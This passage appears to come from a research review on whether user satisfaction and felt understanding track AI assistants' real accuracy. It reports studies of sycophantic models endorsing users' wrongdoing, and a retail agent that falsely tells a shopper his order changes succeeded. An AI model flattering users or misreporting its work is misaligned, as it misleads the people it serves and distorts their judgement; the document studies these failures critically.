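Still, the model whose replies people prefer may not be the one that infers their feelings most accurately. Lubrano and colleagues asked participants several questions about each pair of replies, including which one "better understands how you felt", so preference in this benchmark partly reflects felt understanding. It also reflects whether the reply was supportive, well paced and not too pushy.

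### Agreement that readers overlook

People can only object to something in a reply if they notice it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three behaviours: *soothe* (offering comfort), *reframe* (offering another way to see the situation) and *endorse* (agreeing with the user's account of its causes or of who is to blame). If the man whose sister wants to move in writes that she is using her divorce to take advantage of him, an assistant could soothe by saying that this sounds exhausting, reframe by saying that she may be frightened of living alone, or endorse by saying that she is taking advantage of him.

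In one study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instruction, as the writer's close friend, and as the writer's therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. But as a friend, the model endorsed more and reframed less than it did by default, while as a therapist it did the opposite.

Ninety-four adults without clinical training then judged replies to 30 of the posts. They found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). When asked directly whether each reply showed particular forms of endorsement, a majority spotted 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified (60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 75). Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) similarly reports that AI models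 judged empathic communication almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts.

The lay raters detected endorsement 60 percent of the time, not much below the 67 percent for reframing. There were so few cases that endorsement may be no harder to spot. The trained raters also agreed with each other much less about endorsement than about soothing (0.40 against 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The lay raters were reading replies to strangers, so the study can't show what the people who wrote the posts would have noticed.

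An assistant that agrees with the man's view of his sister may have understood it perfectly, and she may really be taking advantage. But a reply that takes his side and one that questions his account could lead him to treat her very differently, and Chi and colleagues found that replies that differed in this way received nearly the same helpfulness ratings.

### When the feeling and accuracy rise together

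In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that people who received AI-written messages felt more heard than people who received messages written by humans, and that the AI was also better at detecting their emotions. The human writers were untrained, according to a news release from the researchers' university, USC (2024).

People may have felt more heard because the AI read their emotions more accurately, or because it wrote differently. It concentrated on emotional support, while the human writers were quicker to give practical advice. That style could have made people feel heard even if the AI was no better at reading them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the people whose emotions the AI read most accurately also felt most heard. *PAIR* made that comparison for a different system and found little connection.

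As in other experiments, people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. USC quotes Wakslak as saying that this penalty was about as large as the benefit of actually getting an AI message. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were truthful. The AI still detected emotions better than the humans did in that condition, which is the closest to ordinary use because most people who use a chatbot know what it is.

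### Couples and therapists

Psychologists have compared perceived empathy with accurate empathy in couples and found only weak benefits from accuracy. *Perceived empathy, accurate empathy and relationship satisfaction in heterosexual couples* (Cramer and Jowett, 2010) found no significant relation between accurate empathy and satisfaction in 149 couples. *The distinct effects of empathic accuracy for appeasement and dominance emotions* (Le and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which partners who read each other's negative emotions accurately were more satisfied. It also cites work in which accuracy made couples less close, because what people perceived in their partner was threatening.

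Simply Psychology's *Couples’ Emotional Accuracy is a Dance of Truth and Bias* describes a study in which 327 couples kept diaries for 35 days, recording their own emotions and guessing their partner's. People felt more understood when their partner slightly overestimated their anger or sadness. If the same holds for chatbots, a model trained to make people feel understood could learn to slightly exaggerate users' distress. One participant in *PAIR* found her emotions taken too far, which suggests that people welcome only a limited amount of exaggeration.

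Other evidence favours accuracy. *A Test of Competing Models of Empathic Accuracy* reports a preregistered study of 1,126 Canadian undergraduates and people who knew them. Students who were better at recognising emotions had more satisfying relationships, according to both the students and their acquaintances, while students who merely believed they were good at it did not. However, the study measured the students' skill, not whether anyone felt understood by them.

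In psychotherapy, clients', observers' and therapists' own perceptions of the therapist's empathy all predict outcomes better than measures of empathic accuracy do. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) reported this after combining 82 samples with 6,138 clients. It also found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and how well clients did, equivalent to about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes.

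Even if clients who feel understood improve more, it doesn't follow that a therapist needs only to seem understanding. A client who is getting better may credit the therapist, so the improvement could cause the impression of being understood. When clients report both their progress and their therapist's empathy, a generally hopeful client will also rate both highly. And tests of empathic accuracy usually measure how well someone can tell what another person was thinking or feeling at a particular moment, whereas a therapist may help most by grasping a pattern that took months to emerge.

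Seeming to understand also takes more than repeating what a client has said. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, examined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between therapy's effectiveness and whether therapists used empathic reflections, in which they say back what they take the client to mean or feel. They argue that researchers should instead study whether therapists adjust their reflections when clients confirm or reject them. Similarly, 14 of the 19 participants in *PAIR* valued the agent's clarifying and follow-up questions, and one thought it had a good grasp of things after "going back and forth three, four times".

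### Whether the feeling has value of its own

Someone who has had a bad day may only want to feel understood. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man whose father had died said ChatGPT seemed to care about his loss. He opened up more because he didn't feel he was being a burden, although he knew no human was behind the messages. He could have had that benefit even if ChatGPT understood nothing specific about his father.

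Some evidence links feeling understood to better moods. In *PAIR*, participants' valence rose slightly more in sessions where they felt better understood (a correlation of 0.13). Valence fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions where they had to correct the agent, but rose by 0.56 points in other sessions. USC reports that AI responses in Yin's experiment were associated with more hope and less distress.

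Feeling understood may explain less of these improvements than it seems to. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe research in which people benefited from disclosing their emotions for 25 minutes whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI, so disclosure itself may account for some of the benefit. One *PAIR* participant said that writing a problem down made it feel smaller. Quan and colleagues did not include a comparison group that only kept a journal, and people who start a session unhappy will often feel somewhat better a few minutes later anyway. A better mood could also lead people to judge the agent's understanding more generously.

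Even so, when a person comes for comfort, providing it counts as success, and asking whether they felt understood is a sensible way to measure it. If the system misjudged the person's arousal by two points, that gives a developer no good reason to dismiss their relief as an illusion. But the value of feeling understood doesn't make the feeling better evidence that the system understood them, or show that they wanted only the feeling. Most people who feel understood also believe the listener has grasped something about them, and would be dismayed to learn it hadn't.

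An assistant also has to work out whether someone wants comfort. *AttuneBench* let participants choose up to two aims for a conversation, so a person could ask both to vent and to get help with a decision. If the man with the sister only wants to complain, a warm reply that wrongly assumes he is undecided may do him good and no harm. If he also asks for a message to send her, the assistant could make the same mistake and draft one that invites her to talk it over, when he has already decided to say no.

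## When agreement is taken for understanding

Suppose the man turns his sister down by text message, she stops speaking to him, and he asks an assistant whether he did anything wrong. The assistant might reply, "You wanted to tell her before she made plans, and you were afraid you'd give in on the phone. But so soon after a divorce, a text may have felt like a brush-off." Or it might reply, "You did nothing wrong. You have every right to protect your space." The first reply shows an understanding of his view of what happened, even though it questions what he did. The second endorses what he did in words that, like the statements in Forer's sketch, would suit almost anyone.

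An assistant can also state the man's reasons accurately and then agree with them, and often it should, since users are often right. But if people take agreement as the sign of understanding, an assistant that misread him but took his side would seem to have understood him, and one that understood him but disagreed would seem not to have listened. He may also have wanted an honest answer. If so, an assistant that would have said "you did nothing wrong" whatever he had done has not given him what he wanted, even if he is pleased with the answer.

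### Listeners who disagree

People also mistake agreement for understanding when they talk with each other. Ren and Schaumberg (2024), in *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, report 11 studies with 3,396 adults. They controlled how the listener behaved during a conversation and varied only afterwards whether the listener agreed, so the disagreement couldn't have changed how well anyone listened. Speakers still consistently rated listeners who disagreed as worse listeners, across a range of topics and in both video and chat. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for other good impressions of the listener, such as likeability.

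The Psychologist describes one exception, a study in which listeners expressed respect for the speaker's perspective and interest in it, and explained in general terms why they disagreed. Speakers thought these listeners had listened well, but also thought the listeners partly agreed with them. Ren and Schaumberg conclude that it may be "prohibitively difficult" to convey both disagreement and good listening.

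Saluk and Itzchakov (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Listening across the divide* that listeners who clearly convey attention, understanding and good intentions can make a disagreement constructive for the speaker. Their work concerns the speaker's well-being, though, and a speaker could feel better while still overestimating how much the listener agreed.

Ratings of listening are close to ratings of felt understanding, though not identical, since a listener can pay close attention and still miss the point. So when evaluators ask users whether they felt understood by an assistant, some users will in effect report whether it agreed with them.

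### How often models take the user's side

If assistants agreed with users about as often as other people do, this would matter less. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters;
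- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases where the community had decided that they were;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work.

A language model then sorted the replies, and Cheng and colleagues calculated the share that affirmed the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly took a position on it. On the advice requests, people affirmed the action 39 percent of the time, while the models did so about 87 percent of the time on average. The models affirmed 51 percent of the actions that the Reddit community had condemned and 47 percent of the harmful ones.

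The article's main figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points average about 49, and no relative increase could be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate was zero. For the advice requests, a relative increase of 49 percent would take the rate from 39 to 58 percent, but the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

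The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be wrong, so it doesn't show how agreeable people usually are. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear position. The median model took one on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so the 87 percent rate doesn't mean that models approve of 87 percent of what users ask about. Still, when these models took a side, it was usually the user's, so their agreement is a poor sign that they had weighed what the user told them.

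### What an agreeable model did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In another, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an agreeable or a disapproving model for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the group given agreeable replies scored on scales from 1 to 7.

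| | One reply about an imagined conflict | Eight-round chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

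In the conversations about real conflicts, the agreeable model left people about 25 percent more certain that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75 percent of those the AI had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those it had affirmed.

The experiments compared an agreeable model with a disapproving one, so they can't show how much of each difference came from the first making people surer and how much from the second making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as implicit approval. So if an assistant only restates the man's reasons for texting his sister, he may think it agrees with him.

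The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, yet participants often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They were judging impartiality from their own account of the dispute, and a reply that accepted that account gave them little reason to doubt it. Untrained readers in the study by Chi and colleagues often missed endorsement even when asked to look for it.

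Cheng and colleagues showed that agreement makes people trust an assistant more and rate its replies more highly, but they didn't ask participants whether they felt understood. Ren and Schaumberg's experiments suggest that agreement also makes people think someone has listened. Nobody has yet run a study that checks an assistant's grasp of a user's view, varies whether the assistant agrees, and asks the user how well the assistant understood.

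### An assistant that holds its ground

People say they want truthfulness from AI rather than agreement. In an international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain examined how people rate an assistant that puts accuracy first.

The researchers gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different standing instructions to create four personas. The *objective* persona was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The *soft-sycophantic* persona was told to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently. The *hard-sycophantic* persona was told to agree even when it had doubts and to back down whenever the user objected. The *default* persona had no extra instructions.

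Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. They asked factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. They also measured how often each persona accepted the assumptions in a user's message, and how often it cleared both parties of blame when given each side's account of the same conflict.

| Persona | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective persona (five-point scale, adjusted) |
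|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 81.9% | – |
| Default | 50% | 25% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 59% | 41% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 72% | 63% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

All four scored between 53 and 54 percent on a separate test of general knowledge in which nobody argued with them. The instructions therefore changed how the model responded when a user disagreed, but had little effect on its general knowledge.

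The last column comes from a study in which 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the default. Participants also found the objective persona less respectful than each of the others, and trusted it less than the default (3.73 against 4.26).

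Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, even though the hard-sycophantic one gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. One possible reason is that the default was already very agreeable. On one set of questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the objective persona, where 50 percent would mean no tilt towards the user. Satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5, which also left limited room for improvement.

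The personas made less difference to what people believed. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Those who talked to the objective persona became less confident in 13.9 percent of discussions, compared with 3.6 percent for the default, although the evidence for an overall difference in confidence among the four personas was borderline. Naveed and Fain's review of earlier work cites Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain's own discussions were short, averaging 3.4 exchanges, and a five-point scale can't register stronger agreement from someone who already strongly agrees. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that agreeable assistants don't change people's opinions.

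In a second study, 198 other people each drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They then got feedback from one of the personas and revised the drafts themselves. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which persona had given the feedback. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas. The confidence intervals are consistent with differences from the default of up to about 0.2 points. But 64 percent of the participants rated their English as advanced, and a complaint about a wrong delivery may be too easy a task for franker feedback to help much.

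Naveed and Fain call their central finding an accuracy–approval gap, but the name can mislead because the two scores come from different tasks. Accuracy was measured on factual questions with a simulated user, and satisfaction was measured in policy discussions with real people. The question of a four-day week has no correct answer that participants could have disliked. The results show that instructions that made the model more reliable on factual questions made it less popular in policy discussions, not that anyone preferred wrong answers to right ones.

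### Feeling that one has learned

Disagreement may have benefits that satisfaction ratings miss. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. The first validated their thinking, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

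People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that the default received about the same ratings as the sycophantic personas.

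The longer messages can also help an assistant understand the user. A man who has to defend his decision to text his sister instead of calling her will probably explain that he tends to give in on the phone, which puts the assistant in a better position to help him. If the assistant agrees at once, he has no reason to mention it. Hall and Hart's results are compatible with this, but they did not test whether the challenging chatbot understood anyone's situation more accurately.

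People's feeling that they have learned something is also an impression, and Lee points out that the experiment didn't measure whether they made better decisions. Lee cites a South Korean survey in which 449 people had recently used generative AI for mental health or counselling. Of these, 17.8 percent said they had followed its advice in a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't record whether the AI had challenged them or only confirmed what they already wanted to do.

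### Disagreement or manner

Perhaps people disliked the tone of Naveed and Fain's objective persona, and would have been happy with the same opinions from a more tactful assistant. This is plausible because Naveed and Fain told the model to be respectful, but also to "push back directly", skip "unnecessary praise and filler" and point out flawed assumptions unasked. They told the sycophantic personas to be warm and supportive. A participant who preferred one of those could have been responding to its opinions, its tone or both, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell which.

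In their data, the hard-sycophantic persona was not rated higher than the default, as we would expect it to be if people simply rewarded agreement. This favours the explanation based on manner, but it is only a hint because the ratings may have had little room to rise.

Cheng and colleagues have more direct evidence for the opposite conclusion. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, participants read either a warm, human-like reply or a neutral, machine-like one, and replies in each tone either affirmed or disapproved. Agreement raised ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return, while warmth by itself had no significant effect on any of them. However, agreement added less to trust in the AI's integrity when the reply was warm. Tone had no significant effect on how sure people were that they were right.

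Ren and Schaumberg's experiments also support the explanation from agreement, since speakers gave lower ratings to listeners who disagreed with them, although those listeners had behaved no differently. Together, these results make it unlikely that manner explains everything. Manner could still explain much of the objective persona's low score, because that persona may have corrected people bluntly, whereas Cheng and colleagues' machine-like replies lacked warmth but were not necessarily as blunt.

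Researchers would need to vary bluntness and agreement independently to separate the two explanations, using a question with a checkable answer. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts a €100 price by 20 percent, later raises it by 20 percent, and insists to an assistant that it is back to €100, when it is actually €96.

| | Blunt | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the correct answer** | "No. The rise applies to €80, so the price is €96." | "It's natural to expect that, since both changes are 20 percent. But the rise applies to €80, so the price is €96." |
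| **Gives way** | "Yes. It's €100." | "That makes sense, and it's good that you're keeping track. It's €100." |

The objective persona's instructions put it near the top left of this table and the hard-sycophantic persona's put it at the bottom right, so the two differ in both answer and manner. Comparing the two gentle replies would isolate the effect of the answer. If shopkeepers rate them equally, the objective persona's problem was probably its manner. If they still prefer the one that gives way, they are rewarding agreement. The experiment would also need shopkeepers who have the price right, because for them the accurate reply is the one that agrees. If they rate it no higher than the others rate a gentle but wrong "It's €100", accuracy is adding nothing to the ratings.

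Participants should also say what they think the assistant's answer was. The speakers in Ren and Schaumberg's exceptional study approved of tactful listeners partly because they mistakenly thought the listeners agreed with them. A shopkeeper could likewise rate a gentle correction highly while still believing the price is €100.

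## User ratings compared with results on tasks

A shopper asks an online store's AI agent to change the T-shirts in all his pending orders to small purple V-necks. The agent checks his identity, lists the available shirts and reports that both changes "have been completed successfully". The shopper ends the chat satisfied, but the agent has left one of the orders unchanged.

In emotional conversations, researchers can check an assistant's inferences only against what people report about themselves. Changes to T-shirt orders are easier to check, because anyone with access to the store's database can see whether they were made. The shopper's case comes from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), in which three Amazon researchers compared checks of this kind with people's ratings of the same conversations.

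### Satisfying conversations that failed

In the study, a language model played customers with personalities ranging from cooperative to rude, and AI agents handled their retail and airline requests. Software then checked whether each agent had left the database in the right state. Three people who didn't know the outcomes read 150 of the conversations and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Bodhwani and colleagues counted a combined rating of 5 or more as satisfying.

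| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfying | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not rated satisfying | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

The 57.5 percent in the top row is the *satisfied-but-failed rate*, the share of satisfying conversations in which the task failed. This rate has to be compared with the failure rate of all conversations, because a good rating would still have been a helpful sign of success if, say, 90 percent of the other conversations had failed. The overall failure rate was 57.3 percent, so learning that the raters liked a conversation raises its estimated chance of failure by 0.2 points.

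Failed conversations can earn good ratings, just as misread users can feel understood. The raters here were satisfied with failed conversations about as often as with successful ones, at 26.7 percent (23 of 86) and 26.6 percent (17 of 64).

Splitting the scale at 5 discards some information, since it treats a rating of 1 the same as a rating of 4, but the full scale was no better at predicting success. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean that higher ratings always went with success. Bodhwani and colleagues also calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. Perfect ratings would score 1 and random ratings would score 0.5. The users' ratings scored 0.44, slightly worse than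 chance.

The negative correlation is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no reason to think that satisfying conversations fail more often. The close match between 57.5 and 57.3 percent is also partly luck, because with only 40 satisfying conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 71 percent. The correlation is stronger evidence because it uses all 150 conversations, and its margin of error suggests that any positive relationship is likely to be very weak.

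The three raters agreed closely with one another (0.79 out of 1), so careless rating doesn't explain the result. Their ratings reflected something real about how the conversations felt, but it had nothing to do with whether the customer got the right shirt. They also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would use the agent again, and none of these ratings correlated with success either. Of the conversations they rated highly for helpfulness, 63 percent had failed.

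However, the raters were told to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent could feel great without solving the problem. The study therefore can't show how well people would judge whether the agent had done its job if they were trying to. The raters also had no stake in the outcome, because the T-shirts were for a customer played by a language model. A real shopper would eventually see whether the right T-shirts had arrived.

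The failure rate is weak evidence about commercial agents, because the researchers deliberately crippled four of the 12 configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 they ran. The raters evidently noticed broken messages much more readily than unfinished work. Three of the crippled agents had tight limits on message length, which could cut their messages off midway, and they received low average scores of 2.7 to 3.1. The fourth could write full messages but had to stop after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, yet its average score of 4.6 was the second highest of all 12.

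### Highly rated maths lessons

Bodhwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in conversations with AI maths tutors. People rated 31 of these at 8 or more out of 10, and 12 of the 31 (38.7 percent) reached a wrong answer. In one that was rated 10 out of 10, the problem was to count the passes when 11 players each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then congratulated the student on a total of 165 instead of 330.

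This confirms that people can be delighted with a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that their ratings were uninformative, because Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how many of the lower-rated conversations went wrong. Of the 50 graded conversations, 19 had lower ratings. If seven of those went wrong, their failure rate was 37 percent, about the same as for the highly rated conversations. If 15 went wrong, it was 79 percent, and the highly rated conversations failed about half as often.

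### Ratings by the people who did the task

A reader of transcripts may miss things that are obvious to the person who needed the help. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) used ratings from users in 184 sessions, in which people worked with an AI agent to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write a summary of related research. A language model scored the finished work against a rubric for each task, and its scores matched human scores fairly well (a correlation of 0.68 on a sample of sessions).

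Users' satisfaction had almost no correlation with the quality of the work (0.03), and their ratings of the outcome had only a weak one (0.14). The researchers also ran 42 sessions in which people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis and draw a chart. In those sessions, users' ratings of the AI's speed and effectiveness, and their confidence in their own charts, had about zero correlation with quality.

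The ratings did vary with how much reading and writing a session took. For trips, tables and summaries of similar quality, longer conversations went with lower satisfaction (−0.24), while for charts of similar quality they went with greater confidence in the result (0.41). Imai and colleagues suggest that people experience a long conversation as a nuisance when asked about satisfaction, but as an investment when asked about confidence.

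These results answer the objection about transcript readers, but they have their own weaknesses. The analysis left out the 44 of the original 228 sessions that produced no finished work. Users would probably have rated many of those sessions low, so satisfaction might track quality better across all sessions than among the completed ones. A rubric can also miss what a particular user wanted. If it doesn't mention that the Lisbon traveller wants slow days, a plan with six sights a day could score high, and the traveller's low rating would be the more accurate judgement. The database check in *GAUGE* avoids this problem because the customer's request specified exactly what should change.

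### What people expected of the model

Users' expectations might explain their ratings if quality doesn't. In the studies of empathy, people judged the same text differently depending on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of an AI model have a similar effect, and whether that effect persists once people use the model.

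Each of 162 participants worked with one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. They first saw a web page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third saw a page for the model they would use, a third saw one for a better model, and the rest saw one for a worse model. With their model's help, they then recreated a picture using an image generator, wrote a message to apply for a sales job, and invented funny phrases for acronyms, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT.

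Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. Both groups' ratings became more accurate as they worked, but the gap had not closed by the end. GPT-5 scored the quality of their work, which depended on the model they actually used and not significantly on the one they believed they were using.

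Morabito and colleagues then tested possible predictors of how much each person's impression of the model changed over the session: the quality of their work, how far the model had met their expectations, and how much more confident they had become in their ability to do the tasks with it. The table gives standardised coefficients, so a value of 0.47 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor tended to have a change in impression that was 0.47 standard deviations more favourable.

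| Predictor | Change in perceived usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality differs significantly from zero, but both relate quality to the change in a person's impression, not to their final impression. Someone who expects an excellent model and produces excellent work with it has no reason to change their mind, so their good result would add nothing to the correlation. Final impressions could therefore have been more closely related to quality than the table suggests.

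The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better, perhaps because people disagree about which acronyms are funny. Such noise hides real relationships, but it can't have hidden all of them, since the same scores showed that better models led to better work. The strong results for expectations are less impressive than they look, because a person who has just said that a model exceeded their expectations will naturally also say that it is better than they thought.

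The random assignment shows that two people can use the same model, produce equally good work and rate the model differently because of a web page they read earlier. Morabito and colleagues recommend that anyone who collects ratings hide the model's name or ask people beforehand what they expect.

### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

In RealHumanEval, a 2024 study by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, programmers solved problems with AI chat or autocomplete. Models that did better on standard coding tests tended to make the programmers more productive, but the programmers' preferences did not correlate with how well they performed.

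The best-known result of this kind comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

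Programmers may misjudge how much time an AI assistant saves because nobody does the same task both ways. The developer remembers the 119 minutes a task took with the assistant but has to imagine the 100 it would have taken without it. If the assistant made the work feel easier, the developer may assume that working without it would have been slower. Misjudging the time saved is different from being satisfied with a failed task, since these developers may have been happy with good code, but the misjudgment would still affect their satisfaction ratings.

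The slowdown no longer appears to hold. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

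The developers' reluctance is also a kind of rating, and METR thinks it reflects real gains as well as high expectations. People may also be able to tell which tasks suit AI, even if they misjudge how much time it saves. TFD (2026) re-analysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12 percent speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI on the task, so the outcome couldn't have influenced them.

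Self-reported gains have meanwhile become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the same people gave lower answers of between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI leads people to do quick but not very important tasks. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

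None of this shows that current tools slow anyone down, and METR believes they speed developers up. Its latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of unwilling participants by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The experiment did not measure how either group would have done without AI, but researchers could compare the measured difference between the two models with the difference users perceive.

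### When ratings and performance rise together

In other experiments, the assistant that helped people more also got better ratings. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 constantly changing numbers, and participants had to click any that became critical. Before each scene, they read a briefing about some of the problems to come, and during the scene a voice assistant warned them of problems.

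Half of the participants had an assistant that described every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose. It could speak for only a limited time in each scene, after which it just beeped. The other half had an assistant that took account of what they had learned in the briefing. If they already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, it said only "battery low" and used the time saved to warn them about problems they didn't expect.

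| | Assistant that described everything in full | Assistant that left out what people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught late in a scene | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| Scenes in which users rated the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

One assistant was better because it inferred what the user already knew, and participants gave it higher ratings. Participants with the other assistant rated it helpful less and less often as the session went on.

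Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, found a similar pattern with 32 people who answered general-knowledge questions. A system monitored their finger sweat and mouse movements, and offered an explanation from a language model when they seemed to be struggling. Every participant tried three versions, which differed only in whether the system adjusted its timing to fit their needs, at random, or in the opposite direction.

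Participants answered 62 percent of questions correctly with well-timed help, 55 percent with random timing and 51 percent with the reversed version. (The paper's larger headline gain, from 41 to 62 percent, is measured against a set of questions that everyone answered first to calibrate the system.) Ratings of the system's efficiency, dependability and concern for the user's interests followed the same order. Participants also correctly thought they had done best with the well-timed version.

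These two experiments compare averages for whole systems, so they contradict *GAUGE* less directly than they seem to. Das and colleagues compared two assistants, and Liu, Karoui and colleagues compared three versions of one. Neither team reports whether participants gave lower ratings after the scenes or questions that had gone badly. Bodhwani and colleagues compared individual conversations and found no relationship between ratings and task results. Yet if we average their raters' scores by configuration, the eight working agents score about 4.2 out of 7 and the four broken ones about 3.3. A developer who watches only average satisfaction might therefore notice that an update had badly broken an agent without knowing which customers the agent had failed.

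### Whether the user can see the failure

Users could also notice the failures more easily in the drone and quiz experiments than in the customer-service study. When the shop's agent forgot an order, nothing in the chat showed it. When the drone assistant ran out of time, the participant heard a beep instead of a warning. In the quiz experiment, participants could tell when help failed to arrive, and half of them said in interviews that it hadn't come when they expected it. One said, "I was waiting for help but didn't get it". This suggests that ratings track performance only when users can see the failure before they rate.

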